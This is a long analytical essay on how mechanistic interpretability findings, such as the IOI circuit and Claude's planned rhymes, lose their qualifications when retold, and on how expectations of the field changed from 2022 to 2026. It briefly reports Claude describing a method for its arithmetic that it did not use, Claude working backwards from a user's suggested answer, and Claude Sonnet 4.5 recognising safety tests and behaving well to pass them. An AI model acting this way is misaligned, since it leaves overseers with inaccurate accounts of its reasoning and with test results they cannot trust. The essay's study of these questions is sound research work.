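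Anthropic adds that Claude seems unaware of its own method. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, Claude described the procedure taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the 1. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as the graph for the bare sum, so the explanation did not match the calculation the researchers could see. The test covers one sum and one question, but Anthropic says only that Claude "may" have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations.

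VentureBeat leaves out the sum but reports a related case, in which Claude had to calculate the cosine of a large number and the user had suggested an answer. The model worked backwards from that answer to find steps that led to it. A commenter on the forum version of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* writes that in both this case and the couplet, "Claude decides" on the ending and then works out how to get there. This is a fair paraphrase of the rhyme finding, but in the cosine problem the answer had come from the user.

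### Accurate quotations without their context

The encyclopedia article that overstated the role of induction heads describes this research more carefully. It lists addition circuits and "planning" circuits (the quotation marks are in the article) among those that researchers have identified. According to the article, the planning circuits "allow a model" to choose a rhyme before it writes the line, which is true even if only one model has ever done it.

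A second passage names Claude 3.5 Haiku and lists five conclusions, mostly in the researchers' own words. The quotations are accurate, but the editors cut context that limited the claims. In the original, the phrase "internally generated plans for its future outputs" came after "a striking instance of". In the list it follows the verb "forms", which makes one instance read as general behavior. The next item is that the model "works backwards from its longer-term goals". Lindsey and colleagues also wrote this, but they added that they saw it in two examples, the couplet and the cosine problem, which the list omits.

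The editors also repeat a remark missing from the press accounts discussed here. Lindsey and colleagues call complexity their most consistent finding, and write that an accurate description of the model's mechanisms apparently needs an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". This qualification is valuable because it implies that any short account, including the rest of the list, leaves out most of what happens. But readers can't learn from it that the evidence comes from single prompts, since a mechanism can be very complicated and still work the same way in every poem.

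The passage also runs together two steps of the method by stating that the researchers used attribution graphs "to activate and suppress circuits". The graphs only suggest which features to change. The researchers made the changes in a separate experiment on Claude, and that experiment is the main reason to believe that a graph describes Claude and not just the substitute model.

### Support for the broader versions

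Two other groups reached similar conclusions about addition with different methods. According to Ameisen and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons and concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each narrow down the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how models represent numbers and found evidence that a model calculates a sum's remainders separately, such as the remainder after dividing by 10, and combines them at the end.

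Some important features in Claude, such as one for sums that start with 9, don't fit the scheme of remainders. But together the three studies make it fairly safe to write that several language models add small numbers by combining partial answers. They don't show that this holds for long numbers or for sums written in words, which were much harder than sums in digits for most of the models de Varda and colleagues tested.

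The evidence that models other than Claude plan ahead is weaker. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that a chess-playing network represents future moves, which shows that a neural network can look ahead but not that language models do so when they write. They also cite research that found no evidence of planning in small language models and only tentative signs that larger ones look ahead more. VentureBeat's statement that "these models plan ahead" is therefore the least well supported of the retellings.

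In an online discussion of the summary, one reader wondered whether the mechanism was specific to poetry. A reply guessed that models plan this way much more generally, because so many tasks require it. Choosing between "a" and "an", for example, requires some information about the next word. This is a sensible reason to look for planning in other tasks, but looking one word ahead takes much less planning than choosing the end of a line before starting it.

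Researchers outside Anthropic can test whether other language models plan rhymes. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced free software that makes attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, and a website for exploring the graphs. Claude's weights are not public. Finding planned rhymes in an open-weight model would support the claim about language models in general, but it would not show how often Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes.

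## 2026: Measuring how often claims go beyond their evidence

Comparing a few passages can show how a claim about GPT-2 small or Claude becomes broader, but not how often this happens. In an appendix to their February 2026 paper on causality and interpretability, Joshi and colleagues made a related estimate of how often the wording of interpretability papers allows a stronger causal reading than the methods support. They describe it as a pilot study, covering 186 claims from 50 papers.

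The pilot covers only what researchers wrote about their own work, so it can't show which qualifications later writers drop. It also measures only the causal strength of a claim, not whether the claim goes beyond the prompts tested.

### One scale for methods and wording

Joshi and colleagues took a three-level scale of causal evidence from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each claim gets two positions on it, one for the method behind the claim and one for the wording:

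| Level | What it covers | Sample methods | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two things occur together | Training a simple classifier (a probe) to read information from activations | "Correlates with", "is decodable from" |
| 2 | Changing one thing changes another | Activation patching, ablation | "Mediates", "causally affects" |
| 3 | What would have happened in a particular case, or whether a mechanism is necessary or unique | Causal scrubbing, tests of necessity | "Encodes", "performs", "the circuit" |

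The score for a claim is

gap = max(0, level of wording − level of method)

Suppose researchers patch head 6 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small on IOI prompts, and the model's answer shifts from one name towards the other. Patching is an intervention, so the method is at level 2. It supports the claim that intervening on this head changes the answer on the tested prompts. If the researchers instead write "The circuit moves names from subject to output", a sample sentence in the coding instructions, the wording is at level 3 and the gap is 3 − 2 = 1. "The circuit" can imply that no other set of components performs the task, which patching doesn't establish.

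The score does not measure whether a sentence is accurate. The sample sentence would be wrong as a description of the IOI circuit, because the name movers copy the receiver's name, not the subject's, but a correct sentence of the same form would get the same score.

### What the pilot found

Of the 185 scorable claims, 99 (53.5%) had a gap, with a 95% interval of 44% to 63%. Most gaps were one level, typically patching described in the language of level 3. In 23 claims the gap was two levels, as when researchers train a probe and write that the model "encodes" something.

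The 16 papers on circuit discovery had an average rate of 0.64, the highest of any group, compared with about 0.51 for all 50 papers. Both averages give each paper equal weight. The lowest rate, 0.35, came from seven applied papers. Joshi and colleagues suggest that applied researchers avoid gaps between claims and evidence because they describe how well a system works and seldom what the model does internally.

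Claims went beyond their evidence about equally often in abstracts (53.3% of 135 claims) and in the rest of the papers (52.9% of 51). Joshi and colleagues infer that strong wording is a convention of the whole field rather than a result of limited space. That may be right, but 51 claims are too few to rule out a difference of ten percentage points. Many authors also qualify a bold abstract later in the paper, and the similar rates are compatible with this because such qualifications don't change a claim's score.

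### How firm is the 53.5%?

Claude Opus 4.5 extracted the claims and assigned the levels, with human oversight. A check of 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections for 16% of them, mostly to the recorded location of a claim in the paper.

Seven models, including Opus 4.5 again, then coded all the claims from identical instructions. The share of claims they coded as having a gap ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 found a gap in 42%, almost 12 points below its first result, which had involved several rounds of refinement. All seven models agreed on whether a gap existed for only 48% of the claims. The published interval doesn't include this variation in coding, since it reflects only which papers were sampled.

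Joshi and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for the level of the wording. Wording is the harder and more important judgment here, and its score fell below the 0.6 threshold they had set in advance. Agreement between models may also overstate accuracy, because the models learned from much of the same text and could share errors. For example, *Sci2Pol* (2025), a study of how well models turn scientific papers into policy briefs, found that models often label overstated claims as fully supported because they are insensitive to qualifiers.

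Hedged claims count as if they had no hedge, so "may encode" gets the same level as "encodes". This seems to matter little, because the coding notes mention an explicit hedge for only 3 of the 99 claims with a gap, and removing those three claims would lower the rate to 51.9%.

Naming habits matter more, because authors often write "the circuit" to mean the one they found. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims that went beyond their evidence only because of such conventions, the rate fell to 47.0%. They consider 47–54% the robust range, although the spread among the seven models suggests a wider one.

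The coding instructions and the checklist for authors also classify the common verb "encodes" differently. The instructions place it at level 3, so a probing result described with that word has a gap of two, the worst possible score. The checklist treats "X encodes Y" as a level 1 claim, so the same description would pass.

### What a gap means

Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. A gap between claim and evidence means that a reader could conclude too much from a sentence, but the experiment behind it may still be sound. In one of their examples, an unnamed paper describes "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm. The wording is stronger than the methods support, but several groups have replicated the findings.

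A claim with no gap can also go beyond its evidence. The invented sentence "Ablating these heads makes language models worse at agreement" uses the language of interventions to report an intervention, so its gap is zero, but it would still be an overclaim if the researchers had tested only one template in one model. The pilot would also miss a failed test, because it grades the kind of method used, not the result.

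The checklist covers more of this than the count does. Its first four entries concern the quantity measured and whether the method matches the claim. The rest cover which alternatives remain, what the researchers varied (other templates or kinds of ablation, for example), and where the result applies. The sample answer for where the result applies is "GPT-2 small, English subject-verb agreement", which excludes other languages, larger models and different tasks.

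Later writers could therefore find the model, the type of prompt and the measure in a completed checklist. The checklist doesn't require the share of behaviour explained or any failed tests. Joshi and colleagues list generalising from a single set of prompts among the common problems they saw, but don't report how common it was.

### An audit of ten papers

Even when the wording matches the method, a causal claim depends on assumptions. One is that a patch doesn't activate a route that is normally silent, which Makelov and colleagues had shown can fail. In May 2026, Lin and Liu (2026) examined how often authors state such assumptions, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They selected ten papers from four branches of the field and coded each on four points:

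| Code | Question | Ten papers | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | How explicit is the causal claim in the abstract? | 2 explicit, 8 implicit | Implicit |
| B | Does the main text state the assumptions? | 0 in a section of their own, 6 in part, 4 not at all | In part |
| C | Does the paper contain a test that could count against the claim? | 0 yes, 3 in part, 7 no | No |
| D | Do the authors treat a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 in part, 2 no | Yes |

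The "yes" under D reflects a real weakness in how people use the IOI result, because the 87% faithfulness score doesn't test the routes between heads shown in the circuit diagram.

The "no" under C is much harder to accept, because the circuit failed the completeness test and the team ran an experiment with repeated names. The entry makes sense only if C is limited to tests of assumptions the authors formally stated.

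Lin and Liu ask others to state their claims more carefully, but they make two further mistakes about the IOI paper. They write that Wang and colleagues patched ten attention heads, although the circuit has 26. They also say that the team never addressed the possibility of parallel routes, but the circuit's eight backup name movers are such routes.

One person coded the ten papers, and Lin and Liu don't present the counts as typical of the field. In a follow-up, two people coded 30 papers, but they saw only the titles, abstracts and details such as the year and venue. They answered "yes" to question D for 19 or 26 papers, depending on how disagreements were settled. They found no paper with a dedicated section on assumptions, but they weren't shown any sections. Lin and Liu explain this limit in the body of their paper, but their abstract reports that the follow-up found such sections to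 be "absent" without mentioning that the coders hadn't read the full papers.

### How readers take an unqualified sentence

Neither the pilot nor the audit compares a finding with a later description of it. Researchers in other fields have studied both wording that can lead readers to overgeneralise and how findings change when they are retold.

Much of the work on wording concerns generics, which are general statements without a word such as "some" or "most". UC Santa Cruz (2019) gave the example of "What 5-year-olds do", as opposed to "What the 5-year-olds in this study did". DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues (2019), in *Generic language in scientific communication*, found generics in the summaries of 89% of 1,149 psychology articles. In their experiments with 1,578 readers, people judged results to be more important when they were stated as generics.

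"Claude plans ahead" works similarly. The 89% is the share of summaries with at least one generic. Some generics are well supported, so the figure isn't an error rate.

Whether a generic misleads depends partly on who reads it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Each conclusion had a generic, a past-tense and a hedged version. Participants rated how widely the conclusions applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people. The researchers also put the questions to two language models, 50 times each.

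For the generic versions, psychologists' ratings were 0.32 points lower than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' were 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points higher than laypeople's, and DeepSeek-V3.1's were 0.53 points higher. DeepSeek therefore rated the same sentences as about one point broader than the biomedical researchers did.

Peters and colleagues didn't study machine-learning researchers as a group. If interpretability specialists resemble the psychologists, they will tend to read "name movers copy the indirect object" as a claim about certain prompts, and may not realise that newcomers read it as a general law. Using the past tense is an easy remedy. Across all participants, it lowered ratings of how widely a finding applied by 0.36 points and made the finding slightly more credible, whereas hedges such as "might" and "suggests" made findings less credible.

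### What language models drop from summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured loss of scope directly, by comparing summaries with their originals. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten language models, covering 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. Human coders marked a conclusion as broad if it was a generic, was in the present tense or recommended an action. The main measure was

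overgeneralisation = share of summaries with a broad conclusion − share of originals with one

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them had one in 65 cases, so its rate was 45%. Some of the results for these abstracts were:

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbids inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 60% |
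| DeepSeek | 26% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 4% |

Most of the models overgeneralized more when asked for accuracy. Summaries by the three Claude models tested did not differ significantly from the original texts. For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones that medical experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries.

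In one trial, dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo at two weekly doses over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's output described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This description kept the patient group but omitted the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo. These omissions closely resemble the loss of templates and model names in accounts of circuits.

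The percentages themselves don't apply to interpretability. The models date from March 2025 or earlier, and medical journals are unusually strict about broad conclusions. Of the 100 abstracts from general science and psychology journals, 88 already had a broad conclusion, so only summaries of the other 12 could add one. Abstracts about circuits are probably closer to these, since they routinely use the present tense in claims that a model "performs" a task. A count for circuits would need to record which details a retelling leaves out, such as the model's name or the templates.

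Original papers may also contain fewer hedges than they used to. *SciZoom* (2026), a study of scientific summaries, reports that hedging in abstracts on machine learning and language processing fell by 22.8% after researchers began to use language models, while assertive wording stayed about the same. The timing suggests that language models may remove hedges when researchers use them for writing, but it doesn't prove that they caused the drop.

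### Following one claim through its citations

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a single claim through a whole literature. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, is produced in and damages the muscle fibres of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discuss the claim and the 675 citations that support their statements, classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical, and linked the papers into a network.

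Ten of the papers with relevant experimental data received 214 citations between them. The four that supported the claim received 94% of these, and the six that weakened or contradicted it received 6%. Nobody had refuted the critical results, but later authors mostly ignored them. The claim spread largely through reviews, with 95% of the supporting citation chains passing through four review papers by one research group.

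Greenberg also documented how a hypothesis came to be cited as fact. According to one early paper, deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it for the unqualified claim that the deposits come before other damage. Of the 37 citations for this point, 9 led to papers that didn't address it. Two changes in accounts of induction heads look similar. "Might constitute" became "are", and an encyclopedia cited a paper on tiny models for a claim about in-context learning in general.

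The study covers one claim, which Greenberg chose for its importance to patients, so its rates can't be used as estimates for other fields. The method does transfer, and *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* applies it on a larger scale to two beliefs about irrigation, one about food and one about water. The network for water alone has 2,926 documents and 2,803 citations. The researchers checked whether each chain of citations ended in a document that makes the claim without a source or in one that doesn't make the claim at all.

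None of these studies tracks how a circuit finding is described in the papers that cite it, so they don't show how often those papers leave out the model, the prompts or the failed tests. Part of this would be easy to measure with Greenberg's approach. For example, one could take the papers that cite Meng and colleagues for the claim that middle layers store facts, and count how many also cite the evidence against it from Hase and colleagues.

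A similar analysis of the IOI circuit would take more work. In Greenberg's study, the critical results were in separate papers, which authors could cite or ignore. The IOI paper reports both the 87% and its main qualification, the failed completeness test, so a citation alone doesn't show whether an author mentioned that qualification. Someone would have to read each citing sentence and record separately what it leaves out and whether it claims too much.

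## 2022–2026: What was expected of interpretability and how that changed

Leaving out a finding's qualifications matters most when people rely on the finding to form expectations or make decisions. Between 2022 and 2026, researchers, companies and commentators often wrote about what interpretability would achieve, and some named the results behind their hopes or doubts. Their statements help readers check whether retold circuit findings influenced anything beyond the papers that cite them.

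### A circuit as a proof of concept

In October 2022, Redwood Research advertised a paid programme in Berkeley, California, for 30 to 50 people to spend at least a month explaining behaviours of language models. *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* (Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues, 2022) gave three reasons for scaling up the research: a stricter test for explanations (causal scrubbing), better software, and several explanations that seemed to have worked. The IOI circuit was the first explanation listed, and participants would reproduce some of the IOI results at the end of their first week.

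Nadeau and colleagues kept most of the limits on the circuit finding. They named GPT-2 small, gave a sample sentence, and told applicants that removing the circuit did surprisingly little harm because other heads compensated. They were also unsure how often the findings applied to other models or tasks. They left out the templates and the 87%, but concluded only that language models seem to have "some crisp circuits" that researchers can find.

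Their much bigger long-term hope was to tell apart two AI systems that behave identically in training when one of them is deceiving its developers. But they didn't suggest that IOI had brought this close, and they wrote that researchers had explained almost no interesting behaviours of any model.

Other statements from these years are harder to connect to a particular circuit. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) calls mechanistic interpretability the company's apparent "best bet" if making AI safe turns out to be moderately hard. In 2024, Bereska and Gavves wrote that the field aims to "completely specify a neural network's computation", perhaps in a form as explicit as a programmer's pseudocode. Their review presents this as a goal, not a forecast, and describes the IOI circuit as progress on narrow behaviours. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey,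 Chughtai and colleagues wrote that progress in the field promises greater assurance about how AI systems behave.

### From single prompts to an "MRI for AI"

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that recent progress had made him feel "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He said he would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years researchers would be able to use it to reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, much as doctors use MRI scans. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

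Amodei singled out two kinds of progress, circuits and the use of interpretability to test models. He described a test in which one team deliberately put a flaw into a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. His examples of circuits match the Claude research Anthropic had published a month earlier. He explained that when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "located within" circuit makes the feature for Dallas activate the one for Texas, and another circuit then leads to "Austin".

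The name "located within" suggests that the model handles any place this way, but each published graph explains one answer to one prompt. Amodei also wrote that researchers could see "how it plans ahead for rhymes", without mentioning that the team had found planned words in only about half of the poems it investigated. He did acknowledge that Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits by hand, and that he expected a model to contain millions.

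The Dallas example changed again in a newsletter about the essay. The Sequence's *The Need for AI Interpretability* credits Anthropic with finding circuits for "geographic facts", such as the state a city belongs to, and adds that "these examples show interpretability is within reach". The newsletter generalizes from an answer about Dallas to geographic facts, and presents this as evidence for the prospects of the whole field. It also changes the 2027 goal. Amodei had written of detecting most problems, while the newsletter describes tools that reliably reveal what happens inside a model when it makes a decision. That seems much harder, because a problem can be detected without knowing what produces it.

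### Easy cases and early objections

Researchers had warned from the beginning about generalising from easy cases. A 2022 survey by Tilman Räuker and colleagues called for more benchmarks and for tools that engineers could use. In 2023, Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey, published a series of posts criticising the field's reliance on toy tasks and selected examples.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the organisers, made one of the plainest versions of this objection in Redwood's announcement. He wrote that the researchers had chosen behaviours like IOI because they expected them to be easy to explain. He suspected that such tasks were the exception, and that models mostly rely on "huge piles of correlations and heuristics". As evidence, he mentioned a preliminary study in which a model's choice between "is" and "was" seemed to depend on a huge number of small effects. The agreement circuit in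 Pythia-1b, with one head and 18 neurons, later showed that a choice between verb forms can be simpler. But that circuit handles number rather than tense, so it doesn't show that Shlegeris was wrong about his example.

Shlegeris still defended the work. He conceded that it tackled a part of the problem that was probably solvable rather than the biggest uncertainties, and that developing better techniques might be the best direction of all. But he thought studies of easy cases still looked "pretty good". He was still learning from new examples, though he accepted that this might slow down after about ten more projects. He and his co-authors added that explaining behaviours had already improved their tools and led to causal scrubbing. That is a good argument for beginning with narrow cases, especially since Alexandre Variengien used causal scrubbing to expose gaps in the explanation of IOI,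 but it is no reason to expect findings from these cases to hold elsewhere.

Two other objections would apply even if researchers chose their tasks at random. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that running a complex AI system may be the most efficient way to predict it, because its internal details offer no shortcut. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël says that auditing a model for deception is out of reach. He argues that looking at random parts of the model would not be enough, and that nobody has clearly explained how to list every type of feature. His objection also applies to circuits, since even a thousand accurate explanations would not show what happens in the parts that nobody has examined.

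### Hendrycks and Hiscott's case against the field

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied to Amodei in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers. They argued that large AI models are complex systems, like the weather. Meteorologists forecast without following every molecule, and they argued that researchers should likewise study patterns across many neurons instead of individual components.

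They also see a conflict between detail and brevity. An advanced model takes up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up less than a kilobyte. If that explanation captured everything the model does, one should be able to build a much smaller model that works as well. A short explanation must therefore omit unusual cases, where the risks often are.

This is a strong argument against a short explanation of an entire model, but a weaker one against an explanation of one behaviour, because most of a model's terabytes may have little to do with that behaviour. The point about unusual cases applies to both kinds of explanation. The IOI circuit works well on average for its original templates, but it doesn't behave like GPT-2 small when a sentence repeats the receiver's name.

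Hendrycks and Hiscott support their argument with five research efforts they consider disappointing. One is a 2021 study of the language model BERT, in which a neuron seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until the researchers tried a different dataset. Another is the study of Chinchilla. They write that the components identified in Chinchilla did worse when the task format changed "just slightly", and conclude that the explanation was partial.

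Lieberum and colleagues had reached the same conclusion, but Hendrycks and Hiscott's summary leaves out the changes that did no harm, such as different punctuation. Omissions like this can make a result look less general than it was. The summary also describes the components as "a group of neurons", although 32 of the 45 were attention heads.

Joshi and colleagues do something similar when they cite Miller and colleagues for a circuit that proves "brittle under distribution shift", meaning a change in the kind of input. But Miller and colleagues varied the ablation method. The general point is sound, because other researchers have found circuits that fail on new prompts, but Miller and colleagues' result doesn't support it.

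The critique exists in two versions. The one on the AI Frontiers website says that Google DeepMind had deprioritised sparse autoencoders, one method of interpretability. In the newsletter version, Hendrycks and Hiscott make the much broader claim that the company was deprioritising "its work on mechanistic interpretability". The team's own later account supports the website version.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

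Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, explained his change of mind in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in July 2025. He said his early hopes rose after researchers found neurons in image models that detect curves, and after he worked out how a small network does modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. At the time, he thought it might be possible to understand everything important in a model, though he considered failure likely.

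By 2025, he no longer expected that. Models had turned out to be too messy for researchers to rule out deception by explaining nearly everything inside them. He described the change as a move from a low chance of "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance of a "medium big deal", but he did not want people to give up on the field because of it.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Nanda (2025) presented it in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, published on 1 December. The team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of future AI. It would measure progress with proxy tasks, which are concrete tests on current models. One such task is finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

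The team's work on sparse autoencoders did much to persuade it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. The team spent much of 2024 improving these networks, mainly by reducing the error in the rewritten activations, but it couldn't tell what a lower error meant for understanding the model. It learned more from tests on actual tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on sparse features would cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but this was mostly false. The team still considers the method useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but not useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort.

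The team also gave reasons that concern circuits more directly:

- Models can compensate when researchers disable a component, so ablation doesn't give clean information. The IOI team had met this problem in 2022, when backup heads took over from the name movers.
- Many important behaviours now involve long reasoning and repeated use of tools. Most circuit studies explain the choice of a single token.
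- Newer models show behaviour that earlier ones didn't, such as recognising that someone is testing them. This gives researchers more realistic problems to study.

The team's main example is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Anthropic first measured a misbehaviour rate of 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers weakened this recognition with a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's activations in a chosen direction, and the rate rose to about 8%. They derived the best vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, an even narrower basis than the 15 IOI templates. But they judged the vector by whether it changed the test results and didn't claim to have explained how the model recognises tests.

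Practical success can also be limited to the setting where it was shown. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors derived from one dataset often work less well on related tasks. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about the pragmatic approach in general, and argue that causal inference can help researchers tell when success on a proxy task should carry over to other settings.

### The defence of full understanding

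Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also in December 2025. He argues that understanding a model makes it easier to find out why it misbehaves when several explanations fit its outputs, just as a debugger makes it easier to find a software fault than printing a few values at a time. He also argues that future AI will probably differ a lot from current models, and that people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

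Gao measures progress against the IOI circuit, which contains more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each and doesn't explain the neuron blocks. His team trained new models with most of their weights set to zero and explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Since 26 heads have 1,664 channels, the new circuits are more than 200 times smaller. The comparison is uneven, as Gao partly acknowledges, because his team built its models to be easier to interpret, while the IOI team studied an existing one.

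The new test is also harder in one respect, because Gao's team ablated components using averages over all the training text, whereas the IOI team used averages over similar sentences. A circuit therefore gets much less help from components outside it. Even so, Gao admits that every existing method scores zero under the strictest tests researchers can think of.

In a critical reply to Gao's post, a commenter asks what "full understanding" would mean, since no person could hold all the detail in a large model. If the aim is only more robust answers to particular questions, the commenter sees little difference from the pragmatic approach. The commenter used to be more hopeful about such answers, but cites "negative heads" and models' ability to compensate for missing parts as practical obstacles. The IOI paper reports both, although many retellings of the circuit omit the negative heads.

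Another commenter, a mathematician, asks whether explanations might hold only for particular regions of the data. Researchers could then explain every region without explaining the whole. The two groups of agreement templates in GPT-2 small, whose circuits shared almost no connections, may be a small example of this. Such limits would make the ambitious goal much harder to reach, because researchers would also need to know which explanation applies to a new input.

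Many researchers still pursued the older goal. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. These are rough figures for overlapping groups, but they don't suggest that the field as a whole had changed direction.

### The position in November 2026

Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six legitimate research directions. They expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term because it can reveal failures that behavioural tests miss. But they think it's unlikely to be a complete solution for AI safety and recommend using it alongside other safeguards. They write that current methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour, shortly before the year Amodei had set as a target for detecting most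 problems.

They suggest that the most insidious risk may be false confidence. In their invented example, researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and report finding no deception circuit, but the circuit is in the other 70%. They recommend that researchers say how much they examined and limit their claims to match. Researchers who examined only the highest-scoring 10% of components and connections could defend saying that they found no deception circuit there, but not that none exists. Similarly, showing that a circuit works on the tested templates does not show that it explains the task.

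An explanation can fail even after extensive testing. In 2023, researchers explained how small networks learn group operations, a family of mathematical operations that includes modular addition. A second team argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team found both accounts incomplete and combined them in a broader one. All three teams studied toy models, where researchers can examine far more of the computation than in a commercial model.

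Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit validated on selected cases may work differently or incompletely on other inputs, which could mislead someone who uses it to monitor a model. Their main evidence about unfamiliar inputs comes from steering vectors, but the tests of the IOI circuit with repeated names support the same warning.

Yet they overstate a well-known result themselves. In their example, a company uses the editing method ROME to remove a hidden trigger that makes a model reveal a password. Causal tracing identifies one neuron block as "the place that stores this faulty association", and the company edits that block. But Hase and colleagues had found that tracing is almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. The example also restores one block at a time, which had almost no effect in the original study. The edit might still work, since edits succeed in many layers, but an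 engineer who followed the example could wrongly conclude that tracing had found the fault.

### Did the retellings raise expectations?

To show that retellings shaped expectations, one would need a person who had learned of a circuit from an account without its limits, became more hopeful as a result, and would have expected less from a fuller account. The available statements fall short of this:

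| Who | Results named | Reported effect | How they knew of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadeau and colleagues | IOI and two other explanations | Helped justify a paid programme | Their own organisation's research |
| Amodei | Claude's circuits, tests of models | Greater optimism | His own company's research |
| Nanda | Curve detectors, modular addition | Hope of understanding everything important | Others' research and his own |
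| The Sequence | Circuits for "geographic facts" | Interpretability "within reach" | Amodei's essay |

The first three rows are good evidence that narrow results raised hopes and, in Redwood's case, also influenced spending and teaching. But these people had done the research, worked with those who did, or followed it closely, so their hopes didn't depend on careless summaries of it. Shlegeris wrote that Redwood's decision also rested partly on the wish to train people and gain experience with large projects.

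The newsletter is the closest match because its writer draws a general conclusion from an example that was already being presented without its original scope. But Amodei had also said that success was near, and the writer may just have repeated his conclusion.

The evidence for an effect on policy is weaker still. In an essay that mentioned the circuit results, Amodei asked governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability, and to restrict exports of AI chips to China, partly to give interpretability time to mature. But he called these policies good ideas in their own right and had long supported export controls, so he would probably have asked for them without the circuit results. He also thought it was too early to require companies to scan their models.

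Much of the change in mood had other causes. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a popular history from 2026, attributes the excitement of 2023 to sparse autoencoders and says that tens of millions of dollars then went into the field. It traces the later disappointment to sparse autoencoders too. Different teams got different features from the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" could respond to any vaguely religious text, or even to unrelated text. Some circuits had a similar problem, in that labels based on selected examples turned out to be too neat, but these features are a different kind of result.

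Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, writes of "enormous hype" and says that the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. That growth doesn't settle the matter either, because AI models also became far more capable during that time, which gave people a reason to study them whatever they had read about circuits. The failure of circuits on new prompts seems to have played only a small part when expectations fell. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention the Chinchilla study as one of five disappointments, while Google DeepMind put more weight on sparse autoencoders and on how much models had changed.

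Retellings that left out a paper's qualifications could therefore plausibly have raised expectations of interpretability, but this is unproven. To test it directly, researchers could give one group of readers a circuit paper's own account of its scope and another group a typical short retelling, then ask both what they expect interpretability to achieve and how much money they would give it.
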